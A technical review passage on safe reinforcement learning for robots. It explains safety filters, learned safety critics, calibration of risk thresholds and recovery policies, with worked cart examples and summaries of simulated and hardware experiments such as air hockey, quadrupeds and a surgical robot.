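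The plan must be long enough for the robot to reach a safe state. With a horizon of only five steps, or a quarter of a second, the filter could not approve any speed above 0.5 m/s, because the brakes cannot stop a faster cart in that time. Longer plans allow higher speeds but take longer to compute, and for a nonlinear robot the computer may have to solve a difficult optimisation problem many times a second.

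Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, add a fallback for when the search fails. The robot follows the rest of its last valid plan, which still leads to the terminal set. When the model is uncertain, they surround the planned path with a tube that contains the true path with a chosen probability, and keep the whole tube within the constraints. They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum.

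A variant that needs less computation simulates one fixed backup controller, such as full braking, instead of searching for a plan. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* points out that this approach often tests whether the backup manoeuvre would work, rather than whether the policy would stay safe if it continued. If the backup can only brake, for example, the filter may stop a vehicle that was about to steer safely around an obstacle.

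### ATACOM and a robot that plays air hockey

ATACOM ("Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold") changes what the policy's actions mean so that each of them respects the constraints. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), written by the method's developers, compares this to motion on a sphere, where a point stays on the surface if its velocity is always tangent to it.

A constraint such as "stay in front of the wall" describes a region rather than a surface. ATACOM therefore adds a *slack variable* $\mu\ge 0$ that measures the distance to the limit, which turns the constraint $k(s)\le 0$ into the equation $k(s)+\mu=0$. The solutions of this equation form a surface, the *constraint manifold*. The method also lets $\mu$ change only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero.

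Suppose the policy directly sets the speed $u$ of a gripper at a distance $x$ from a wall. With the exponential form of the slack rule and a tangent direction of unit length, the gripper's actual speed is

$$\dot x=\frac{\rho(x)}{\sqrt{1+\rho(x)^2}}\;u,\qquad \rho(x)=e^{\beta x}-1$$

With $\beta$ = 10 per metre, the gripper moves toward the wall at 86% of the commanded speed when it is 10 cm away and at 10% when it is 1 cm away. At the wall it cannot move any closer. Motion parallel to the wall always keeps its full speed. For a whole arm, the same calculation uses matrices. It also cancels any drift toward a constraint and pulls the robot back if small errors move it off the surface. The method does not need to solve an optimisation problem at each step.

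In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) used ATACOM to train a real seven-joint Kuka arm to hit an air hockey puck into a goal. The 21 constraints covered the joint angles, the table's edges and the heights of the mallet, wrist and elbow. The policy first trained in simulation, where it scored in 87% of attempts. On the real table it scored in only 12%, because the arm and the puck moved differently there.

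The arm then practised for 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours, while a second robot put the puck back after each attempt. Liu and colleagues ran 100 test episodes after every 500 practice episodes. The success rate had fallen by the first test because the predictions of future reward learned in simulation did not fit the real table. It reached 71% by the end. A conventional motion planner scored in 30% of attempts, though it hit the puck about a quarter harder.

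The largest constraint violation in the test episodes was close to zero. Unlike most hardware results for filters, this one involves a fast task with contact and thousands of learning episodes. However, it comes from a single training run, and the reported violations cover only the test episodes, not the training between them.

ATACOM also considers only one step at a time. In simulation, several moving obstacles could trap a robot where it had no safe action left. The engineer must choose constraints that rule out such traps, so the difficulty of finding a good $h$ remains.

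### Filtering in simulation and then removing the filter

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) use a barrier function to filter exploration only in simulation. They then run the finished policy on a real Unitree G1 humanoid without a filter, because noisy estimates of the robot's state make one hard to run on the hardware.

The barrier functions $h$ use simple models. For obstacles, $h$ is the distance between the robot and a cylinder, minus both radii. For stairs, $h$ is the distance from the swinging foot to the next riser. At each simulated step, the filter corrects the proposed velocity. An extra reward term penalises the policy in proportion to the proposal's violation of the barrier condition and the size of the correction, so the policy can learn to propose actions that need no correction.

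Yang and colleagues tested the two components separately in a simple two-dimensional navigation simulation. The table shows the share of 1,000 random layouts in which the agent reached its goal.

| Used in training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
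| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

A policy trained with the filter alone did worse when the filter was removed than a policy trained without one, presumably because it had come to rely on the corrections. Most of the safety that remained without the filter came from the reward term. Adding the filter during training raised the success rate by less than one percentage point, or by about four points when the researchers added random disturbances to the motion.

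On hardware, the G1 steered around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. It also climbed stairs 30 cm high, where a policy trained without the barrier function caught its feet on the risers and stumbled. Yang and colleagues do not report the number of trials. All exploration took place in simulation, so the hardware tests evaluated only a finished policy and give no evidence about safe learning on a real robot. The barrier function also provides no guarantee once the filter is removed.

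### When the model is wrong

The most serious weakness of all these methods is that their guarantees fail when the model's error exceeds the assumed bound, as with the cart on the wet floor. Assuming a wider bound leaves the policy less room to learn.

In a simulated version of the air hockey task, Liu and colleagues gave ATACOM different values for the arm's maximum speed. With the correct value, 0.1% of episodes contained a violation. Values that were too high caused more violations because the method issued commands that the arm could not carry out. Values that were too low generally caused fewer violations but slower shots. It is therefore safer to underestimate a robot's abilities when they are uncertain.

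Another remedy is to check the model during operation. Fisac and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to the accelerations that their model did not explain. The policy kept control only while the state was inside the safe set and the probability that the true disturbance lay within the assumed bound was above a threshold.

They tested this with a second, lighter quadrotor and a fan. The safe set allowed for disturbances of up to 2 m/s², which was plenty in still air. About 45 seconds into the flight, they switched on the fan, which stood on the floor and blew sideways and slightly upward. Holding position against the wind affected the quadrotor's vertical motion in a way the model did not include. Without the check, the quadrotor hit the ground several times despite its filter. When the check was used, it detected the mismatch near the floor and kept the quadrotor away from that region for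 the rest of the flight.

The same check also compensated for an error in the learned model. In another flight, the quadrotor used its first ten seconds of data to compute a new safe set, which was too large. Its measurements soon came close to the assumed bound, and the filter repeatedly kept it away from the ground until 20 seconds of data gave a better estimate. But the check can react only after the robot measures something unexpected, so a sudden gust just above the floor might leave no time to climb. Fisac and colleagues call their fast version of the check a heuristic without a global guarantee.

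A small deviation from the model can also put the robot in a state from which a predictive filter finds no plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, add a second optimisation problem that tolerates some constraint violation and so always has a solution. Its solutions steer the robot back to states where the original filter works. They demonstrated this with numerical examples, not on a robot. Even with a perfect model, delays and the time between commands can cause constraint violations.

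### Does filtering slow learning?

A filter can also interfere with learning. When it overrides the policy, the robot's motion reveals little about what the policy's own action would have done. In Fisac and colleagues' flight that began with a fall, the filter intervened so often during the first 40 seconds that the algorithm received little useful data. A policy without information about the filter may also keep choosing actions that the filter overrides, which makes the robot jitter at the edge of the safe set.

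Reports on the overall effect differ. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances* (2024) found that training with a filter typically takes longer than adding the filter afterwards. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found the opposite, that filtering reduces the amount of data needed, because the policy spends no time on crashes and unsafe states. They also subtract a penalty from the reward for each correction:

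$$r'=r-w\,\|u_{\text{policy}}-u^*\|^2$$

and start every episode from a state that the filter can certify as safe. In flight tests with a small Crazyflie drone, a policy trained without the filter followed its path poorly once the filter was switched on. A policy trained with the filter and the penalty flew more smoothly and more accurately.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not reduce the performance that learning eventually reaches. The proof treats the filter as part of the environment, so an algorithm that would converge in an ordinary environment also converges in the filtered one. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action would take the robot out of the largest possible safe set, so every safe policy remains available, including the best one. In a simulated benchmark, the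 filtered policies caused no violations during training and performed at least as well as unfiltered ones.

The proof covers the end result of learning, not its speed, and real filters are rarely perfect. A filter that assumes the cart can brake at 1.6 m/s² when it can brake at 2 m/s² permanently rules out some safe behaviour.

Part of ATACOM's slowdown occurs because it scales down motion away from a constraint as well as toward it, which makes it hard for the policy to get away. In the gripper example, a gripper 1 cm from the wall also retreats at only 10% of the commanded speed. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by calculating whether an action would bring the robot closer to each constraint. The method ignores a constraint for the current step if the action doesn't move the robot closer to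 it. The gripper still slows down on its way to the wall but can leave at full speed.

Magliano and colleagues compared the two versions on simulated air hockey and quadrotor tasks, with 15 training runs for each. The directional version learned faster on every task and generally performed better at the end. Both versions kept violations close to zero, although the directional one caused somewhat more early in training, when the robot moved more freely. In the task with the full Kuka arm, its faster movements could also cause small violations because the model left out the motor torques and the low-level controller. The researchers have not yet tested the method on a real robot, and they name learning air hockey from scratch on hardware as a goal for future work.

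## Learned critics that predict failure

A model-based filter needs equations that describe the danger, and for many failures nobody has them. For example, we can easily see that a robot hand has dropped a cube, but we can't easily write down every grip from which the cube will slip. A *safety critic* is a neural network that learns to estimate the chance that taking a given action in a given state will lead to a violation. Its training data only need labels for the steps where a violation occurred. Because the critic needs examples of failure, most of these methods collect them where failures do little harm, usually in a simulator.

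### From recorded crashes to a risk estimate

The robot stores each step as a state $s$, an action $a$ and the next state $s'$, together with a label $c$ that is 1 if $s$ is a violation and 0 otherwise. The critic $Q$ should satisfy the Bellman equation

$$Q(s,a)=c+(1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

where $a'$ is the action that the policy takes in the next state. In a violation, $Q$ is 1 and the episode ends. Everywhere else, it is the discounted average of its value one step later.

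Training draws stored steps at random, computes the right-hand side with a slowly updated copy of the network, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. At first, only the last action before each crash gets a high value. Further rounds of training pass part of that value back to earlier actions, one step at a time. While the robot operates, a filter rejects any proposed action with $Q(s,a)>\epsilon$ and gets another from the policy.

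Suppose the cart moves toward the wall at 1 m/s, or 0.05 m per step, under a policy that never brakes. The critic's value is $\gamma^k$ when the cart is $k$ steps from contact, and the alarm triggers when this value exceeds the threshold $\epsilon = 0.3$. With $\gamma=0.7$, the value rises from 0.24 to 0.34 three steps before contact, so the alarm triggers 0.15 m from the wall. The cart needs 0.25 m to stop, so it crashes. With $\gamma=0.9$, the alarm triggers eleven steps before contact, at 0.55 m, and the cart can stop with 0.30 m to spare. Triggering the alarm at exactly 0.25 m would require a $\gamma$ of about 0.79.

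If the cart never brakes, the crash is equally certain at all of these distances. The value falls with distance only because of the discount, so a threshold of 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance of crashing. The threshold and the discount together determine how many steps before the crash the alarm goes off.

Predicting a failure also helps only if a better action is available. If the policy never proposes braking, the robot can still hit a wall even if the filter rejects every action the policy proposes.

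### Learning a new task under a trained critic

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) presents SQRL ("safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning"), a method that splits training into two phases. In the first, the robot learns an easy task in a place where failures are tolerable, and the critic learns from those failures. In the second, the robot learns a harder task while the critic screens its actions.

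The critic's loss is the squared error described above:

$$J(\psi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_\psi(s,a)-c-(1-c)\,\gamma\,\bar Q(s',a')\big)^2\Big]$$

$\psi$ stands for the network's weights and $\bar Q$ is the slowly updated copy. The critic learns from recent runs in which it screened the actions. Data from the random early policy would make the critic too pessimistic, because even a careful action looks dangerous if reckless ones usually followed it. During pretraining, the method also favors actions whose predicted risk is just below the threshold, since these are the most informative about where the boundary lies.

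In the second phase, the policy proposes several actions, the filter removes those whose predicted risk exceeds the threshold, and the robot takes one of the rest. If the filter removes them all, the robot takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. Training also penalizes predicted risk, with an adjustable weight, so that the policy learns to propose fewer actions that the filter would reject. Recovery RL, a later method, instead hands control to a separate policy near danger.

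All of the experiments were simulated. On a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell in during only 1% of episodes while learning. A Minitaur, a small quadruped, learned to walk at 0.3 m/s and then to run at 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time while learning to run, and about three times as often without the critic. With the critic, a five-fingered hand that had to rotate a cube dropped it less often than with any other method tested, but the unconstrained learner became better at the task. As intended, the navigation agent took the long way around the pits at a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge at 0.2.

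Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy in the second phase stays below the threshold, but only under strong assumptions. The critic must be exact, and its data must cover every state and action that the new task will involve. Every state that is not yet a violation must also offer an action that leads to another non-violating state, which is not the case for a cart 1 cm from the wall and moving toward it at 1 m/s.

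### Overestimating risk on purpose

A network's estimate for an action that nobody has tried is a guess, and a guess that is too low can cause a crash. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train the critic so that such guesses come out too high. Their loss adds a term to the squared error:

$$\min_Q\ \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\ a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

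$D$ is the set of recorded steps, $\pi$ is the current policy and $y$ is the target from the Bellman equation. The term with weight $\alpha$ lowers the predicted risk of recorded actions and raises the predicted risk of actions the current policy would choose. These effects cancel when the policy repeats recorded actions, but the predicted risk of new actions stays high because no recorded data lower it.

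The robot draws up to 100 candidate actions and, among those below the threshold, takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. The threshold depends on how the last batch of episodes went:

$$\epsilon=(1-\gamma)\,(\chi-\hat V)$$

where $\chi$ is the allowed failure rate and $\hat V$ is the rate in that batch. With $\gamma=0.99$, an allowance of 3% and a recent rate of 1%, $\epsilon$ is just 0.0002. If the recent rate was 4%, the threshold is negative. No action then passes, and the robot takes the least risky candidate at every step.

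Bharadhwaj and colleagues also limit how much each update can change the policy, and prove that with high probability the next policy's chance of failure is at most

$$\chi+\zeta+H\,\big(H\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}-\Delta\big),\qquad H=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate, $\delta$ is the limit on the policy change, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in risk that the new policy causes in any state. With $\gamma=0.99$, $H$ is 100. If $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon_C=0.001$, the policy change alone adds 1.4 to the bound, which is more than the maximum probability of 1. The critic must overestimate by more than 0.004 on average to bring the bound below 1, and by about 0.014 to cancel the 1.4.

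The experiments covered five simulated tasks: two navigation tasks with traps, two block-pushing tasks with a Panda arm, and one walking task with a Laikago quadruped. The method had up to 50% fewer failures during training than earlier methods, with similar or better task rewards. A stricter failure allowance led to fewer failures but slower learning.

Even with an allowance of zero, the simulated robots failed quite a few times, because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The failure rate dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes of up to 500 steps each. On a robot that runs at 20 Hz, that would be up to three and a half hours of operation with an unreliable critic.

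### Learning the worst margin instead of a probability

A failure label wastes information. If the cart stops 2 cm from the wall, every step of that run has the label 0, exactly as if it had stopped a metre away. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, instead train a network to approximate the Hamilton-Jacobi value, the smallest future margin under the best control, without the grid that the exact calculation needs. With $l(s)$ as the current distance to the nearest constraint, the equation is

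$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,l(s)+\gamma\,\min\Big\{l(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big\}$$

Without the discount, the equation would be $V(s)=\min\{l(s),\max_a V(s')\}$, which can have more than one solution. For a cart that can only stand still 1 m from the wall, both $V=1$ and $V=-5$ satisfy it. With the discount, only $V=1$ does. *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains that, in general, the discounted equation is a contraction, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. It also interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues for another step.

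However, the discount makes the critic too optimistic. If a painted line replaces the wall and the cart starts 0.20 m from it at 1 m/s, the cart stops 5 cm past the line even under full braking, so the true value is −0.05 m. The equation gives about −0.04 m for $\gamma=0.99$ but about +0.03 m for $\gamma=0.9$, which would classify the state as safe. Users therefore choose a $\gamma$ close to 1 or intervene before the value reaches zero.

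The method also needs a measured distance to the constraint at every step. A robot can measure its distance to a wall, but rarely how close a cube is to slipping. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a good estimate takes many samples, which is a problem when the robot must stay safe while collecting them.

In hardware tests, a learned margin worked well on a wheeled delivery robot moving at constant speed. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports that the robot completed all ten obstacle layouts with the learned filter, compared with seven for the best planner without one. The researchers had trained the critic only on synthetic warehouse data. On the real robot, the critic's value occasionally dipped slightly below zero, meaning the robot had left the predicted safe set. The robot still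 avoided collisions because the researchers had modeled the obstacles as larger than they were.

### Constraints stated in plain language

Most critics learn one fixed definition of failure. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user show the robot an image of the situation to avoid, and treats any state that looks similar enough as a failure. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) replaces the image with an instruction such as "avoid the milk box". A large pretrained model compresses the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings into one list of numbers, called a *latent*. A worst-margin critic then estimates the safety of each action from that latent, so one critic can enforce different constraints in the same scene.

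So far, the filters let many collisions through, even in simulation. In a task where an arm carries a block past other objects, the arm hit a forbidden object in 76% of episodes without a filter and in 46% with an image-based filter. In a table-wiping task, the rates were 84% and 72%. The filter also made the arm much worse at both tasks. With it, the arm delivered the block in 40% of episodes instead of all of them, and wiped away 6% of the dirt instead of 62%.

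Poor vision explains only some of the collisions. When the critic received exact object positions, the arm did better at wiping, colliding in 48% of episodes, but it also collided in 46% of carrying episodes. In a separate test, the nominal controller steered the arm directly toward an object named in the instruction. While carrying, the arm hit 26% of familiar objects and 52% of objects that were new to the critic.

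The distance to the named object still came from the simulator during training. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model could detect failures from images instead. The best of eleven models recognised 95% of the safe scenes but only 56% of the failures, and several others classified nearly every scene as safe.

### What the training data leave out

Failures are rare in the data. If a policy crashes in 1% of its 500-step episodes, only one step in 50,000 carries a failure label, so a network that always predicts zero would match 99.998% of the labels. As the policy improves, new failures become rarer and the network can forget the old ones.

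*Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026) gives the critic a second output, which learns from near misses such as coming too close to an obstacle or approaching it fast. In simulation, the system cut the share of episodes with a collision from 59% to 29% in a medium-sized maze and from 65% to 41% in a large one. For an arm reaching past an obstacle, the share fell from 70% to zero. The system also corrects actions and includes a recovery policy, so the near-miss labels may explain only part of the improvement.

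Searching for the safest action can make the critic's mistakes worse. Suppose 100 candidate actions all have a true risk of 0.4, and the critic's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest estimate will typically be about 0.15, so a filter with a threshold of 0.3 will approve the action whose risk the critic underestimated most. Training the critic to overestimate risk counteracts this, but only to the extent that the extra term in the loss outweighs the errors.

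The estimate also depends on the policy that produced the data. A critic trained on data from a cart that never brakes rejects coasting at 0.55 m, although a cart with working brakes could safely coast for several more steps. If the data come from a policy that always brakes in time when it can, the predicted risk of coasting at 0.55 m is zero. At 0.28 m, coasting for one more step makes a crash unavoidable, but braking afterwards delays contact until the ninth step. The value is 0.39 with $\gamma=0.9$, so the filter correctly rejects the action, but only 0.04 with $\gamma=0.7$, so the filter approves it even though a crash is certain.

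Such a critic can become wrong when the task changes. Its prediction that the cart is safe at 0.55 m depends on the cart braking later, and a policy learning a new task may stop braking. The published SQRL algorithm does not update the critic during the second phase, so it relies on the filter to block unsafe actions that the changed policy would otherwise take.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

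A filter can miss an alarm by approving an action that leads to a violation, or raise a false alarm by rejecting a safe action. Lowering the threshold on predicted risk reduces missed alarms but increases false ones. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) notes that systems for screening robot actions generally use the critic's confidence as a score, without a guaranteed error rate.

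In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) trained a critic that gives positive scores to states the robot can recover from and negative scores to states where failure is unavoidable. In theory, the filter should intervene when the score reaches zero. They trained the critic in a simulator fitted to data from a soft silicone limb, which had to stay within 30° of vertical. The simulator's typical error was about 15°. On the real limb, the filter worked only with a threshold of 90 instead of zero, which kept the limb within the limit but made the filter very conservative.

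*Conformal calibration* replaces such manual tuning with a rule. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) took 598 unsafe actions that the critic had not trained on and set the threshold at the eleventh-lowest predicted risk. A new unsafe action then has at most a 2% chance of getting through, if it comes from the same distribution as the 598. This holds even for a poor critic, though a poor critic raises more false alarms.

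The rule was tested in a simulated maze where a block could appear in different places. The critic received its input from one of three encoders, networks that compress the camera image and motion readings into a latent representation.

| Encoder | Unsafe actions missed | Missed when the block was the hazard | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to predict motion for planning | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
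| Trained for planning and safety together | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Trained on safety labels alone | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three met the 2% target on average, within sampling error. But the planning encoder had dropped the block from its latent, so its filter missed 15% of the hazards the block caused. The error rate for one kind of obstacle can therefore be much higher than the overall rate.

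Stricter targets make the filters refuse more safe actions. To miss only 0.2% of unsafe actions, the filter with the planning encoder had to refuse 67% of safe ones, and the filter with the safety encoder had to refuse 28%. Even with a 2% miss rate, a filter has about a 64% chance of missing at least one of 50 independent unsafe proposals during exploration. The calibration data came from random actions, and Mootz and colleagues have not yet extended the guarantee to the actions that a planner proposes.

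The most informative hardware test is in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025). A Franka arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and a learned filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72 °C. The filter failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials with only a colour camera, but succeeded in all 20 with an added infrared camera.

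Kim and colleagues also counted both kinds of error on recordings from the arm, with each network predicting 16 steps ahead. Their figures imply that the colour-only network missed about 18% of the unsafe moments and raised false alarms at 17% of the safe ones. The network with infrared missed slightly more, about 20%, but raised almost no false alarms. The miss rates on recordings therefore did not predict the large difference on the hotplate. In one recording, the colour-only network predicted overheating even though the arm was lifting the pan. This may explain the failures, because a filter is unlikely to intervene when the predicted outcome is the same either way.

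Accuracy figures can mislead in a similar way. A simple classifier identified overheating from the colour images with 87% accuracy. When safe and unsafe moments were given equal weight, its accuracy was 63%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

In another test, the arm tipped an opaque bottle of rice 50 times without a filter. The camera-only network predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the motions that caused one. A network that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made that mistake only once. The camera could not show whether the bottle was full, and changing the filter's threshold would not supply that information.

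Walking robots show a similar dependence on sensors. Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, tested learned worst-margin filters on a real Unitree G1 humanoid with a bin near its path. Without a filter, the robot hit the bin in all ten set-ups. A camera-only filter trained in simulation allowed eight collisions, and five after further training on 157 real trajectories. A filter that combined the camera with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, allowed two collisions before the further training and one after it.

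Before the extra training, the camera-only filter overrode 49% of the commands and the combined filter 38%, yet the camera-only filter was less safe. Li's trials do not measure false alarms separately, because the robot needed an intervention in every set-up. *FAITH* (2026), which also runs a learned safety critic on a G1, reports only qualitative hardware demonstrations, with no count of either error.

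## Recovery policies that take over near failure

A safety critic can reject a dangerous action, but the robot still needs a safer one. Several methods use a second policy to choose it. The *task policy* learns to maximise reward, while the *recovery policy* takes control near danger and brings the robot back to a safe state. A switching rule determines which policy controls the robot at each step.

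### Learning to undo an action

One of the first deep-learning versions, *Leave no Trace* (2017), grew out of the need for someone to put the robot and its objects back in place after each trial. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues trained one policy to do the task and another, the reset policy, to undo it. The two take turns, so the robot can practise without help.

The reset policy also makes exploration safer. Its training produces a value $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$ for each action. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one 0, this value is the probability that the robot can still return to its starting state after the action. When the value falls below a threshold, the reset policy takes over before the robot carries out the action. To guard against errors in the value, the method trains 20 value networks and switches to the reset policy if any of their values falls below the threshold. As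 the reset policy improves, the robot can explore farther from its starting state.

A person has to step in only if the robot fails to return after a set number of attempts. In a simulated task where an arm pushes a puck, the method reached the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. A simulated cheetah running along a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets and ended with a higher reward, since it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

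All of these experiments were simulated. Because the method learns from failures, it does not prevent the first fall off the cliff. Many useful tasks, such as cracking an egg, are also impossible to undo.

### Recovery RL step by step

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, require only a return to a nearby safe state. They also give the learner examples of violations before it starts on the task. The method works as follows:

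1. Collect violations. A person or a simple program causes them on purpose. In a simulated task where a gripper must lift one block without toppling its neighbours, a program moved the gripper toward the block and added random errors. This gave 20,000 recorded steps, 363 of them with violations.
2. Pretrain. The safety critic learns from these data with the Bellman equation from the previous section, and the recovery policy learns to choose actions with low predicted risk.
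3. Switch. At each step, the task policy proposes an action $a_{\text{task}}$, and the robot carries out

$$a=\begin{cases}a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a_{\text{task}})\le\epsilon\\ a_{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

4. Record the step twice. The critic and the recovery policy learn from the action that the robot carried out. The task policy learns from the action that it proposed, even if the robot did something else.
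5. Update both policies and the critic, and continue.

Storing the second record in step 4 is called relabelling. Suppose the cart is 0.28 m from the wall, moving at 1 m/s, and the task policy proposes coasting. The critic predicts a crash, so the recovery policy brakes. If the task policy learned from the braking action, it would get no data on coasting from this state. Its estimate for coasting would remain a guess, and if that guess was too high, it would propose coasting whenever the cart returned to this state. The recovery policy would brake each time, so the task policy would never learn to propose anything else.

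Relabelling records the cart's slowdown as the result of proposing to coast at this point. The takeover becomes part of the task policy's environment, and if it reduces reward, the policy learns to propose a different action. Without relabelling, the simulated gripper rarely completed the block task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues removed other components in the same task. The method did much worse without pretraining, but freezing the critic and the recovery policy after pretraining did far less harm. The method still worked well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000, but not with fewer.

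The recovery policy can be a network that directly outputs a low-risk action, or a planner that uses a learned model of the robot's motion to search for a sequence of low-risk actions. The planner did much better on the block task. The researchers suspect that the planning compensates for some of the critic's errors.

### Recovery RL on a surgical robot

The hardware test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a cable-driven surgical robot with delicate, expensive arms. The tip of the arm had to get within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. The policies received only a small colour image from an overhead camera, not the tip's measured position. For pretraining, the researchers drove the arm toward the nearest obstacle from random positions and recorded 6,000 steps, 649 of which contained violations. The results do not count these deliberate violations.

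Recovery RL generally reached the target more often and hit obstacles less often than both an unconstrained learner and one that penalised predicted risk in the policy's objective. Its ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the better alternative. The unconstrained learner made no progress from the harder of the two starting positions. The evidence is limited because each method had only three training runs, all on a single arm among fixed obstacles, but the learning took place on the real robot.

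Thananjeyan and colleagues also found that, in most of the simulated tasks with enough violations to analyse, the recovery policy was usually already active when a violation occurred. It was active in about 85% of violations in a maze and over 95% in the block task, but in 27% to 55% when the gripper also had to avoid a moving arm. In most of these failures, the critic predicted the danger, but the recovery policy could not avert it or took over too late.

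On the real surgical robot, the critic had approved the task policy's action at every violation, so a better recovery policy would have made no difference at that moment. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the method could call a human supervisor where recovery is hard to learn. This could help in the simulated tasks, but on the surgical robot the method would not have called a supervisor before these violations.

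### A quadruped that learns with a recovery controller

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the learned critic with explicit limits on the robot's state. On an A1 quadruped, the recovery controller takes over if the body is below 20 cm or above 30 cm, tilts by more than about 15°, or moves sideways or rolls too fast.

Deciding when to hand control back is harder. If the recovery policy does so as soon as the robot is back within the limits, the task policy may push it straight out again. Yang and colleagues therefore use a simplified model of the body to simulate the next few steps under the task policy, and keep the recovery policy in control if the model predicts that the robot would exceed a limit. In simulation, looking 0.32 s ahead cut the number of falls from 551 to 204 in a task with narrow foot placement. It also nearly doubled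 the use of the recovery policy and slightly lowered the reward.

On the real robot, the look-ahead took too much computation, so the recovery controller ran for one second each time. This controller was a conventional one tuned in simulation, and it worked better on hardware than a learned recovery policy. The hardware experiments therefore tested the limits and this controller, but not the model-based rule for handing back control.

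| Task on the real robot | Training time | Falls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk with less energy | 45 min | 0 | 34% less energy than the normal trot |
| Catwalk, with the feet close together | 29 min | 0 | Feet 9 cm apart, 41% closer than normal |
| Balance on two diagonal legs | 28 min | Fewer than 5 | Up to four hops, compared with two before training |

Yang and colleagues report 115 minutes of total hardware time, but the times for the three tasks add up to 102 minutes. The difference may be time spent walking back to the start or changing batteries. In *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, Yang (2022) reports exactly four falls in the balancing task.

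The policies for the first two tasks started from scratch, while the balancing policy had already trained in simulation. However, each policy chose only features of the gait, such as step frequency and foot placement, and a conventional controller computed the motor torques. This is much easier than learning to set every joint, as *A Walk in the Park* does. Even so, without the recovery controller, the robot could not complete the ten runs needed for a single policy update without falling.

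The researchers also tried their own version of Recovery RL on the catwalk task. Both methods avoided falls up to the first policy update, but the recovery policy was in control for 76% of the steps with Recovery RL and 7% with the explicit limits. The learned critic was too pessimistic because it had trained on a policy that tried to cause violations. However, the researchers had to tune the explicit limits on the real robot under a random policy, and the fall counts cover only the learning after that tuning.

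### Recovery in tasks that need contact

In SRL-VIC, Zhang and colleagues apply Recovery RL to a task in which the robot cannot stay away from the hazard. An arm must push a peg through a maze it cannot see, moving past loose obstacles without exceeding a force limit. The policy chooses the direction of motion and the stiffness of the controller, between 300 and 1,000 N/m. The critic and the recovery policy receive only force and torque readings, not the peg's position, so they cannot simply memorise where the walls are.

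In simulation, a fixed stiffness of 300 N/m caused the fewest violations, but the arm got stuck because it was too soft to push the obstacles aside. With variable stiffness, the arm became stiffer in the direction of motion when it met an obstacle, and it achieved more successes per violation than with either fixed setting or without a recovery policy.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the trained policy on a real Franka arm. It succeeded in four of five trials, and in all six trials after they retrained it in simulation with noisy sensor readings. In a maze with a different shape, the arm did not find the exit but stayed within the force limit. All the learning took place in simulation, so these trials show that the policy transfers to hardware but do not show that an arm can learn the task safely on hardware.

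### How takeovers bias learning

Many learning algorithms are *on-policy*, which means they assume the current policy chose every recorded action. This assumption fails when the recovery policy takes over. Suppose that at 0.28 m, the task policy would brake 5% of the time and coast otherwise, but the recovery policy always brakes. An algorithm that attributes these actions to the task policy counts braking 20 times too often.

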